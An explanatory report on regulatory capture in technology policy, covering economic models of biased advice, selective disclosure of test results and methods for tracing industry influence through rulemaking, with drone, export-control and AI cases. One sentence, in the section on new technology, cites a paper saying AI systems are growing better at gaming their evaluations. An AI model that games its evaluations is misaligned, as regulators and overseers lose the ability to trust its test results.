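# Regulatory capture in technology policy: how reliance on industry expertise biases rules and how institutions can counter it

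## What regulatory capture is and why technology regulators rely on industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Since the middle of the twentieth century, political scientists and economists have used the idea to explain why a railway commission might come to protect the railways, or why a bank supervisor might overlook risky loans. In technology policy, an agency that writes rules for drones, security software or artificial intelligence (AI) needs facts about how those products work, and the companies that make them hold most of those facts. The agency therefore cannot do its job without help from an industry that has a stake in its conclusions.

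### From statute to enforcement

In the United States, Congress usually passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to turn it into specific requirements, mainly through notice and comment, a procedure that dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the steps. Before publishing a proposal, agency staff gather information, partly in informal conversations with people and organizations with an interest in the subject. If the draft is significant, a White House office reviews its costs and benefits. The agency then publishes the proposal with its reasoning and data, and anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The Act sets no minimum period, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), though an executive order recommends at least 60 days. The proposal,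 the comments and the agency's documents make up a public file called the docket.

The agency must base its final rule on the facts, data and expert opinion in the record, not on the number of comments for each side, and must answer the main criticisms when it publishes the rule. This protects a well-informed minority from a letter-writing campaign, but it also makes technical data more valuable, which favours those who have it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Guidance, inspection, enforcement and sometimes a court challenge follow the final rule.

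The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated drones this way. Its proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), was open for public comment until 2 March 2020 and drew about 53,000 comments, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *3, 2, 1—Done! Remote ID Rule is Final*. The proposal would have required drones to send their identity and position over the internet to a private service provider. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped that requirement and kept a simpler one, that drones broadcast a signal directly. Aviation Today (2021) reported that Wing, a drone-delivery company, opposed the change. The FAA cited security, privacy and connectivity problems as its reasons. Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply, and operators had until September 2023.

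The FAA rule that followed kept a large role for industry. It states the results that drone equipment must achieve and leaves the technical method open. Anyone may propose a method, and the FAA encourages standards bodies to do so, but the agency decides whether to accept it. Each manufacturer then files a declaration that its own product complies.

### Influence and harm together

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. This is narrower than the common use of "capture" for any rule that a company likes. If drone makers show the FAA that a proposed test would damage their equipment, and the FAA fixes the test, they have influenced the rule, but it isn't capture because nobody is worse off. If the FAA misreads accident data and writes a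 useless rule that no company pushed for, that isn't capture either, because industry influence didn't produce the rule.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly: an industry's intentional action must direct regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". A company's profit from a rule is therefore weak evidence of capture, since rules that serve the public can also benefit companies. The definition covers statutes as well as agency decisions, so a law that the industry itself created can still be a case of capture if it harms the public. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, arguing that AI companies have no need to capture rules they created.

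The public interest is the harder part of the definition to pin down. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should aim to do, and the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Anyone who alleges capture has to say which account of the public interest they are using and state it so that evidence or argument could refute it.

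### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

The best-known theory of why industries get their way comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The government has a power to compel that no company has, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. Another was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start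 since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler's explanation of why voters put up with this drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule gives five firms 20 million dollars each and costs 100 million people 2 dollars each. The firms gain 100 million dollars and the public loses 200 million. Any one of the firms could spend several million dollars lobbying for the rule and still come out ahead, even if the other four paid nothing. For a consumer, an hour spent reading the proposal would be worth more than the 2 dollars at stake, and would have almost no chance of changing the result. A million-dollar campaign against the rule would cost only one cent per person, but nobody is in a position to collect the money, and people who refused to pay would benefit just as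 much if the campaign succeeded.

A similar pattern appears in AI policy. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. They excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much substance, and individuals had written about four-fifths of those. Businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 comments that passed all the filters, more than any other group.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis required. State limits on truck weight in the early 1930s did fit the thesis, since they were tighter where trucks competed more closely with the railways. But in the tests on occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, as Stigler acknowledged. A fifty-year assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another economist, has since offered a softer version, which Conversable Economist's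 *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. In this version, a rule can do some good and still shelter large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The US bank reforms of 2010 had a similar effect, and many smaller banks left the market.

### Rules too strict and rules too weak

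Stigler worried about rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and contrast it with "corrosive" capture, in which firms get a rule weakened, narrowed or left unenforced. They think corrosive capture has been the more plausible worry in recent decades. In one of their examples, two federal bank regulators ruled in the years before the 2008 financial crisis that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised.

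A large company asking for a licence requirement it can already meet is a warning sign of an entry barrier, while one asking for an exemption, a higher threshold or a voluntary standard is a warning sign of corrosion. Public debate about AI has focused on entry barriers, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared corrosion, or no regulation at all. Some pointed to lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, where companies sought a wide exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for the strictest duties.

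Capture also varies in how much damage it does. A well-written safety rule might leave the public 10 billion dollars better off. If lobbying cuts that gain to 6 billion, the capture is weak, because the public still does better than with no rule. If lobbying turns the gain into a loss of 1 billion, the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture by results, not motives, so an official who cared only for the industry could still run a weakly captured agency.

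Strong capture is a reason to abolish a rule or replace it, and replacement makes more sense where the problem is corrosion. Weak capture is a reason to repair the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect, from case studies rather than a count, that strong capture is far less common than weak. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that statutes aimed at particular technologies tend to entrench the largest companies, and that the general law of fraud, contract and injury usually serves better. That may be true of some statutes, but the risk of capture alone supports doing without a rule only where the capture would be strong.

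### Incentives, culture and information

Industry influences officials in several ways. The most familiar is through incentives such as campaign donations, gifts, threats of a political fight and the prospect of a well-paid job. Cultural influence is harder to see. Officials who share a background or a social circle with the people they regulate, or who admire them, may start to think like them without any payment or pressure. Engstrom (2013) describes this as a "creeping colonization of ideas". As early as 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the new federal railway commission, because the older it grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that writers have quoted this letter for decades as evidence of capture, although it is only a prediction.

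The third route to capture is information, which deserves the most attention in technology policy. Firms can choose which facts an agency sees or give its staff more material than they can read. These tactics can work even when officials are neither corrupt nor sympathetic to the industry. A ban on gifts, for example, doesn't help an honest agency engineer who has seen only the tests a company chose to show. Researchers have used formal models of biased advice to work out how much such an official can still learn.

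This advantage may not lie in public comments. Tran and colleagues found that comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations carried 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and they conclude that there is little support for treating comments alone as a means of information capture. But trade associations, which often speak for industry, were among the groups that cited more. Counting citations also misses a company's unpublished knowledge, which is likely to be its most valuable information.

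### Why new technology deepens the dependence

Firms in a new field tend to have four things that a regulator lacks: the systems, the test results, the equipment to repeat the tests, and most of the people who could interpret the results. Each gap makes the others worse. If an agency has no access to a system, even its skilled staff can only read the company's report on it. Even with access, an agency may not know what to look for if it has no specialists.

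*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* presents a model of "complex" policy domains like technology, where the firm has the knowledge of what different policies would do. In the model, the agency can learn about the domain only by watching how the firm regulates itself.

Regulators who talk with developers every week may still know less than those conversations suggest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from the sociology of science between interactional expertise, which lets a person discuss a field credibly with its practitioners, and contributory expertise, which lets a person do the work. AI governance relies on interactional expertise, which the paper argues becomes inadequate as systems become harder to understand and better at gaming their evaluations. Disclosure by the company is then no longer enough, because the company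 may not understand the system either.

Technology also changes quickly, so a regulator's knowledge of last year's AI model may already be out of date, whereas what a bridge inspector learns stays useful for decades. In the United States, a new AI agency would also inherit unresolved problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the federal government never dealt with the problems of the markets AI is built on, such as cloud computing, search and app stores, and that one result is "vast technical and business opacity".

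### The case for listening to industry

Regulators should still work with the companies they oversee. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and a view of what happens inside firms. Rules written without that knowledge can be unworkable or apply to the wrong people.

For example, in May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, proposed to require export licences for products connected with "intrusion software" (programs that can break into computers and networks). The aim was to limit the spread of hacking tools, but defenders use many of the same tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control* recounts critics' argument that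 the definition was broad enough to cover those tools. The proposal drew hundreds of complaints. Within days of the comment deadline the department said it would rewrite the rule, The Washington Times (2015) reported, and the government later sought to renegotiate the international agreement behind it. The bureau did not issue a replacement until October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) combined new controls with a licence exception for authorized cybersecurity exports.

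This resembles corrosive capture in that an industry objected, legislators joined in, and the agency retreated. The industry clearly had influence, but it is less clear that the public was harmed, partly because the objections did not come only from companies with something to sell. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the proposal was "overbroad, vague" and would damage the work of defenders. Bratus also declared strong ties to industry in the same letter. Such ties are common among specialists in a young field, which makes a fully independent second opinion hard to find.

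## Working out how much a regulator can learn from an interested firm

When independent advice is scarce, a regulator may have to rely mostly on the firm's own account of its product. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this situation with models in which an informed party with a stake in the outcome advises an uninformed party who has to decide. The models leave out a great deal, but they yield fairly definite answers about how much of the advice a regulator should believe and when it should get its information another way.

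### Advice that nobody can check

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In a regulatory version, a drone maker knows how risky its new drone is and the aviation regulator does not. The risk, m, is a number between 0 and 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator chooses a level of stringency, y, on the same scale and wants it to equal m. The firm wants a lower level, m − b, where b measures the gap between their interests. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the rule and its own ideal, which is (y − m)² for the regulator and (y − m + b)² for the firm. The firm can say anything without penalty, and the regulator knows b but cannot check what the firm says.

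The regulator cannot get exact reports from the firm. If the regulator believed every number, a firm with a risk of 0.60 and a b of 0.05 would report 0.55. The regulator would expect this and add 0.05 to each report, so the firm would subtract another 0.05, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that the regulator can get only vague advice. The firm reveals which of several ranges the risk falls in, and the regulator sets the rule that is best on average for that range, which here is its midpoint.

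*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, gives the condition that fixes the ranges: a firm whose risk lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. Let L be the length of the range below the boundary and K the length of the range above it. The regulator's two possible rules then lie L/2 below the boundary and K/2 above it. The firm is indifferent only if its ideal rule, which lies b below the boundary, is halfway between those two rules. This gives K = L − 4b, so each range is 4b shorter than the one below it.

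With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 shorter than the one before. Three ranges fit: 0 to 0.533, 0.533 to 0.867, and 0.867 to 1. A fourth would need a negative length. The firm can therefore credibly report only "low", "medium" or "high" risk. "Low" is the least informative report because it covers more than half the scale. The regulator can take a report of high risk almost literally, because admitting high risk brings the firm a stricter rule.

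The regulator's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or 0.0159. With no advice, it would set every rule at 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.0833. Advice from an interested firm thus removes about four-fifths of the loss, if the gap in interests is small and the regulator reads the messages correctly. This is the largest reduction that advice can achieve. Sobel points out that there is always a "babbling" outcome, in which the regulator ignores the firm's messages and the firm has no reason to say anything meaningful.

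At b = 0.25 the second range would have to be a full unit shorter than the first, which leaves no room for it, so nothing the firm says is credible. This also hurts the firm, because its expected loss is the regulator's plus b². Averaged over all the risks it might have, the firm would do better if the regulator could learn the truth.

### Asking, delegating or testing

A regulator could also let the firm decide. The firm would then set y = m − b, and the regulator would lose b² every time. Or the government could pay for a public test of the drone. Suppose the test leaves an expected loss of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 on the scale.

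| Gap in interests (b) | Regulator's loss if it asks the firm | Loss if the firm decides | Loss with a public test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

At b = 0.05, letting the firm decide is the best choice, because the firm uses everything it knows and biases the result only slightly. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that handing over the decision beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. At b = 0.25, the public test is by far the best choice.

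Public testing is therefore worth most where interests diverge most. This holds even if a statute forbids the regulator to delegate, because compared with asking the firm, the test saves about 0.006 at the smaller gap and 0.073 at the larger one. An agency with a single laboratory should probably use it for the questions where the firm has most to lose from the truth, even if other questions are technically harder.

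Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the firm's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A firm that expects a veto will propose what the regulator is likely to accept, so the regulator learns less from the proposal about what the firm knows. The FAA has roughly this kind of veto, since it can accept or reject proposed technical methods for drones, but it takes proposals from anyone, which the model does not allow for.

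These results depend on several assumptions, and some are doubtful in technology policy. One is that the regulator knows b exactly. If it lets the firm decide, believing that b is 0.05 when it is really 0.25, its loss is 25 times what it expected, whereas the test performs the same whatever the firm wants. A regulator that thinks the two values equally likely should choose the test. The results also assume that the firm knows m, but developers of a new system may not. Finally, they assume that the test costs nothing and that the firm cannot influence or prepare for it.

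The model also assumes that the firm wants stricter rules for riskier products, though less strict than the regulator wants. The firm might want this because of liability or fear for its reputation. A firm that wants the weakest possible rule regardless of risk cannot credibly tell the regulator anything, however small the stakes, because it would always send whichever message produced the weakest rule.

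The model is also too pessimistic because it considers only one risk, while real products have several. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that an adviser can sometimes rank things credibly even when it can't credibly say how large any of them is. A drone maker might be believable when it says that battery fires are a worse problem than lost signals. A regulator could use that ranking to decide where to send its inspectors, even if it should discount the firm's estimate of either risk.

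### Evidence that a firm can prove

The discussion so far has covered only what a firm says, but firms also hand over test reports, and in many settings forging one is a crime. Most of the theory treats lying as either free of consequences or impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where a firm can lie but faces consequences, such as audits and penalties. The case where lying is impossible is the most useful for a regulator to understand, because a firm can still mislead by leaving things out.

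Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that withholding information should not work. For example, every drone might have a certified safety grade from 1 to 5, all equally common, which its maker could show or withhold. If all the makers kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, 3. Makers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by showing their certificates. That would lower the average among the silent makers to 2, so makers with a 3 would come forward, followed by makers with a 2. Only makers with a 1 would have no reason to disclose their grade, and the regulator could identify them by their silence.

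This means a regulator can simply assume the worst about anything a firm could have shown and did not. Sobel notes that this requires both sides to agree on what counts as better evidence. The regulator must also know what information the firm has. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explains that managers may withhold facts whose release would not hurt the business partly because outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information to release. A silent firm may then have bad news or no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* similarly finds that, for advisers in general, doubt about what the adviser knows is enough to rule out full truth-telling.

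Consider a firm that runs ten tests and shows the regulator three, all passes. Say that a safe drone passes any one test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe drone 50 per cent of the time, and that the regulator starts out thinking the two equally likely. What it should conclude depends almost entirely on what it knows about the other seven:

- If it believes that the firm ran only three tests, the chance that the drone is safe rises to 85 per cent.
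- If it knows that the firm ran ten and was free to show them all, it should read the missing seven as failures. The chance that the drone is safe is then less than one in ten thousand.
- If it thinks three tests and ten tests equally likely, the answer is about 44 per cent.

The last figure takes the firm's strategy into account. A firm that ran ten tests and passed between three and seven does best to show only three passes, because it then looks like a firm that ran only three tests. If it passed eight or more, it does better to show them all. After seeing three passes, the regulator is slightly more doubtful than before it saw any evidence. Even so, a firm that failed seven of its ten tests raises its chance of being believed from almost zero to 44 per cent, while an honest firm that ran three tests and passed them all sees its chance fall from 85 to 44 per cent.

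None of the three reports is false, so a penalty for false statements would change nothing here. *Strategic Argumentation* models advisers who cannot lie but can choose what to show, such as a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis. Requiring firms to register each test before running it, which honest firms have a reason to support, would help much more because the regulator would then know how many results to ask for.

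### When opponents bring out the truth

A regulator that cannot tell how many tests there were could look for someone who wants to disclose the other seven. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers cases where the parties can prove what they say, and finds the common belief that competition among them brings out all the relevant facts only partly right. A sophisticated regulator that knows what evidence exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because it can draw the right conclusion from one firm's silence. A regulator without that knowledge needs help, but adding more parties does not generally provide it.

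The exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who later studied competition in persuasion, restate the condition as requiring that some party want the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose the drone maker faces a residents' group that wants the drone grounded, and both have access to all ten results. The maker will disclose every pass and the group every failure, so even a regulator that believes whatever it reads will have the full set.

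Two drone makers competing for customers might each expose a defect found only in the other's product. But if a danger is common to all drones, both makers gain from a lax rule and neither wants the danger known. The number of parties at a hearing is therefore a poor guide to how much the regulator will learn.

Shared funding defeats the arrangement in the same way. If the residents' group gets most of its budget from drone makers, the hearing still appears to have two sides, but when the risk is high, nobody there gains by proving it. The regulator may even do worse than if it had heard the maker alone, because it would have been suspicious of a lone firm's silence but may take a supposed opponent's silence as a sign that the risk is low. Partial funding is harder to judge, because a group might speak freely on small matters but withhold the one finding that would hurt its donors most. A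 regulator should ask who pays each of the opposing parties and whether any of them would gain from showing that the risk is high.

Opponents also have to find the evidence, which takes work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may do that work better than one neutral investigator. Suppose an investigator earns a bonus whenever its evidence moves the decision away from the status quo. Once it has found a good argument for approval, it has no reason to look for one against, because the two would cancel out and the bonus would disappear. Using an advocate for each side avoids this problem because each is paid to argue in only one direction. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, concludes that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial agents. In a dispute over drone safety, however, the maker already has a paid advocate, and the opposing advocate needs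 money from a source that drone makers don't control.

### Lobbying as free staff work

In all of these models, the interested party tries to change what the decision-maker believes, but lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbying is often a kind of matching grant rather than persuasion or vote-buying. The lobbyist gives selected legislators policy information, political intelligence and labour so that they can do more of what they already wanted to do. The grant is a matching one because the legislators also have to put in some effort of their own.

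Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, but an agency short of engineers is in a similar position. Suppose it has 500 staff hours left in the year and two unfinished drone rules, one on noise and one on permission to fly over towns, each of which needs 500 hours. The industry wants the second rule and offers 300 hours of test design and cost analysis for it. If the agency accepts, it finishes that rule with 200 of its own hours and has 300 left, too few to finish the one on noise.

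Everything the industry supplied may have been accurate, and the agency may have supported the rule all along. Scepticism about biased advice would not have helped, because the industry influenced which rule the agency finished. Whether this harms the public depends on what the agency would otherwise have worked on. Evidence of this influence would be in the agency's agenda and the authorship of its drafts, so a search for false claims in the record would miss it.

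### A regulator that hides what it knows

The models above also assume that the regulator wants the right answer. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a legislature oversees an agency that may learn the regulated firm's true costs. The agency cannot invent a finding, but it can hide one by reporting that it learned nothing. The firm may reward it for doing so with money, an easy life or the prospect of a job.

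Suppose a carrier can provide a service for 60 million dollars, but the legislature knows only that the cost could be as high as 100 million. To be sure of getting the service, the legislature offers a fixed price of 100 million. If the agency reveals the true cost, the price falls to 60 million, so the agency's silence is worth 40 million to the carrier. The legislature could outbid the carrier by paying the agency well for its findings, but that is expensive. It could also make silence less valuable. For instance, if it reimbursed the carrier's costs and let the carrier keep a quarter of whatever it saved below 100 million, the agency's silence would be worth only 10 million.

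Laffont and Tirole found that a well-designed system responds to the threat of capture in this second way, by reducing what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. This weakens incentives, because a carrier that keeps a quarter of its savings will try less hard to cut costs than one that keeps them all. Guarding against capture therefore has a downside for the public even if no official ever hides anything.

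Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* also argues that a group has more power when its interest lies in inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves the legislature knowing less about the industry. The working-paper version explicitly rejects Stigler's view that regulation goes to whichever group offers the most for it. An agency can do a favour for a firm that wants a finding buried simply by keeping quiet. It can't do the same for a consumer group that wants the finding published, since the legislature already pays it to publish. Better engineers and laboratories would let an agency learn more, but they would also give it more to hide unless someone outside could see the results.

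## Tracing industry information through the making of a rule

An outsider who wants to know how a company's information affected a rule can start by picking one provision that matters to the company, such as a definition, threshold or exemption, and collecting every dated version of it, from the earliest draft to the guidance that follows the final rule. For each change, the investigator notes the reason the agency gave, finds where the supporting facts first appeared and works out who supplied them. Dates alone rule out some suspicions, because a company can't have caused a change that the agency made before anyone asked for it.

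A match between a company's request and a change in a rule is weak evidence of influence unless it is compared with what other parties requested and got. Suppose a company asked for 20 changes to a drone rule and got 5. Its influence is less clear if a residents' group also got 5 of its 20, or if the residents had asked for most of the same changes. The list should therefore cover every party's requests, including those that failed. It should also cover provisions that stayed the same, since a company that likes a draft will want the agency to leave it alone. This comparison can establish influence, but showing that the influence amounts to capture requires a separate test.

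### The choice of problem and definitions

Industry can influence a rule before anyone drafts it, when officials decide which problem to address and how to describe it. In their 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, Wei and colleagues also asked which channels of industry influence mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and "information management", which mostly means withholding or selecting facts, in 9.

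These counts measure how many experts shared a concern, not how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking, which may have prompted some answers. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and most did not think US AI policy had already been captured.

An AI ethics researcher said that companies treat the demographic diversity of generated text and images as the measure of ethical AI, which draws attention away from jobs and inequality. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have far more statistics than anyone else. If an agency adopts a company's metric, the data it later collects will measure what the company chose to measure, even if every number is accurate.

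At this stage, an investigator can look for the earliest use of a definition or metric and follow it into the proposal. The records to search are agencies' requests for information, their published lists of planned rules, workshop programmes, hearing transcripts and companies' policy papers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, did something similar with six US Senate hearings on AI oversight. Leach coded 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses by theme to identify the dominant assumptions about AI, especially those that came from industry.

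Transcripts can show who first used a phrase in public, but not who persuaded whom, because a senator and a company may hold the same assumption for different reasons. They also omit problems that nobody raised, which an investigator has to find in other sources, such as injury reports, lawsuits and the work of regulators in other countries.

### OpenAI and the definition of high risk

A case from the European Union shows how to trace a definition. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. In 2022, while the EU institutions were still amending the text, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as its language model GPT-3 should not be classed as high-risk by default. Billy Perrigo reported this in Time in June 2023, using documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules.

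One of the documents was a paper OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues cite Perrigo's report as evidence that companies often support regulation less in private than in public.

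The documents include a dated request, a specific provision and a later text that matches the request, but they don't establish that OpenAI caused the change. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and legislators may have had their own reasons for dropping the amendment. Parliament's version also added separate duties for the developers of such models, so OpenAI did not escape regulation, and an investigator who looked only at the deleted amendment would overstate how much the company won.

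### Contacts before the proposal

In the United States, much of the negotiation over a rule happens before the public sees it. Wagner, Barnes and Peters explain in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) that the courts have unintentionally encouraged this. If a final rule departs too far from the proposal, a court may make the agency hold another round of comments. Agencies therefore try to publish a nearly finished proposal, and to do so they need to hear early from the people who might sue.

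The article follows a complete set of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air emissions from their early development until after they became final. It argues that participation was unbalanced at the stages the public sees least, and that this affected the rules' content. To write such rules, the EPA needs to know how industrial processes work, and companies have that knowledge in-house. Even an official who distrusts industry therefore has good reason to call a company first. One EPA employee described the relationship as "we help them; they help us".

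A federal appeals court held in 1977 that agencies generally don't have to record in the public docket any contacts made before a rule is proposed, although they should record later ones. A docket may therefore show no early contacts even if there were many. Better sources are officials' calendars, visitor logs, emails obtained through freedom of information requests, and early drafts that name their authors. The drafts matter most if a company helped the agency by doing staff work for free.

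Lobbying disclosures also help, but US reports name the client, issue and agency without describing what anyone said. Registers of meetings have the same weakness. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. That is good evidence of unequal access, but a company can have ten meetings and get nothing from them. A regulator can make its work much easier to trace by filing a short note of each early contact, including what the visitor asked for and what data they left.

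### Written comments

The comment stage is the best documented and most studied. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined 40 low-profile rules from four federal agencies. Business interests had filed 57 per cent of the comments, and the changes between proposal and final rule tended to favour business. Golden's (1998) earlier study of eight rules found instead that agencies mostly resisted major changes, and that the changes they did make tended to favour commenters who already supported the proposal.

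Yackee and Yackee studied five times as many rules, so their finding deserves more weight. But they chose rules that attracted little attention, where one would expect business to do best, so their result may not hold for heavily publicized rules. Opponents are often absent, which makes a company's omissions more likely to go unnoticed. Cary Coglianese's study of EPA rules, cited by Wagner and colleagues, found that businesses took part in 96 per cent of them and national environmental groups in 44 per cent.

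Comparing the wording of a proposed rule with that of the final rule is slower than counting how often the agency mentions a comment when explaining its decision, but it is a much more reliable way to measure influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarize the results, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record they could defend in court.

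In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues counted the citations in 2,664 comments on 40 AI dockets, although one of their statistical models lists only 26 dockets. A business comment of typical length contained about 4 citations. At the same length, comments from civil-society organizations had 2.32 times as many and comments from universities 2.40 times as many, or a little over 9 each. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

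Business comments contained fewer citations than those from every other group except individuals, which suggests that companies were not capturing agencies through the documented evidence in their comments alone. Businesses also did not stand out for citing themselves. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, 13 were civil-society organizations and 10 were businesses.

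The study does not cover private meetings, however. A company that has spent six months explaining its test results to agency staff has little reason to cite them in a public comment. Sparse comments would be expected from a company with no influence, but also from one that had used its influence earlier. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the citations affected any rule, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation.

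### More than an agency can read

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) argues that well-resourced participants gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit. The law encourages this volume because a party that fails to raise an objection in its comments usually loses the right to raise it in court. Careful lawyers therefore include every objection they might later need.

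The agency can fall behind quickly. Suppose a docket holds 12,000 pages of technical comments, and the agency has three engineers who can each read 40 pages a day carefully. They would need 100 working days to read everything. If they have only 60, they will skim or skip 4,800 pages. A public-interest group with one scientist would fall much further behind and may drop out of the proceeding.

Large numbers of comments are a different problem from long ones. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent very long ones that appeared to be aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A long engineering report takes an agency more work than thousands of copies of one letter, which it only has to read once.

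The citation counts from the AI dockets can't show whether overload occurs there. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and excluded every attachment after the first, but a company that wanted to overwhelm an agency would submit long comments with many attachments. There is little other evidence of overload in AI policy. Only one expert in the study by Wei and colleagues raised it, citing the many industry comments on a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

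An investigator can check for overload by counting the pages each party filed, including attachments, and how many arrived in the last few days of the comment period. Staff time sheets and a list of the groups that stopped taking part also help. These records don't show whether a party intended the overload, because complicated rules attract long comments for good reasons. Padding is easier to recognize if the agency asks each party for a ten-page summary and then checks how much of the full filing bears on it.

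Companies can also give an agency too little information. The experts' examples of information management included OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies' claims to have no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. The most useful record of such withholding is a dated list of the agency's questions and the company's answers. The list will show delays and refusals, but the agency can't verify an answer of "we don't have that" unless it can find out what the company measured.

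### After the comment period

A rule's text can still change after comments close. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules, and outside groups can ask to meet with its staff. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied lobbying during the review of more than 1,500 rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied. They measured changes in the rules' content, while some earlier research had relied on the budget office's own record of whether a rule changed, which counts even punctuation edits as changes.

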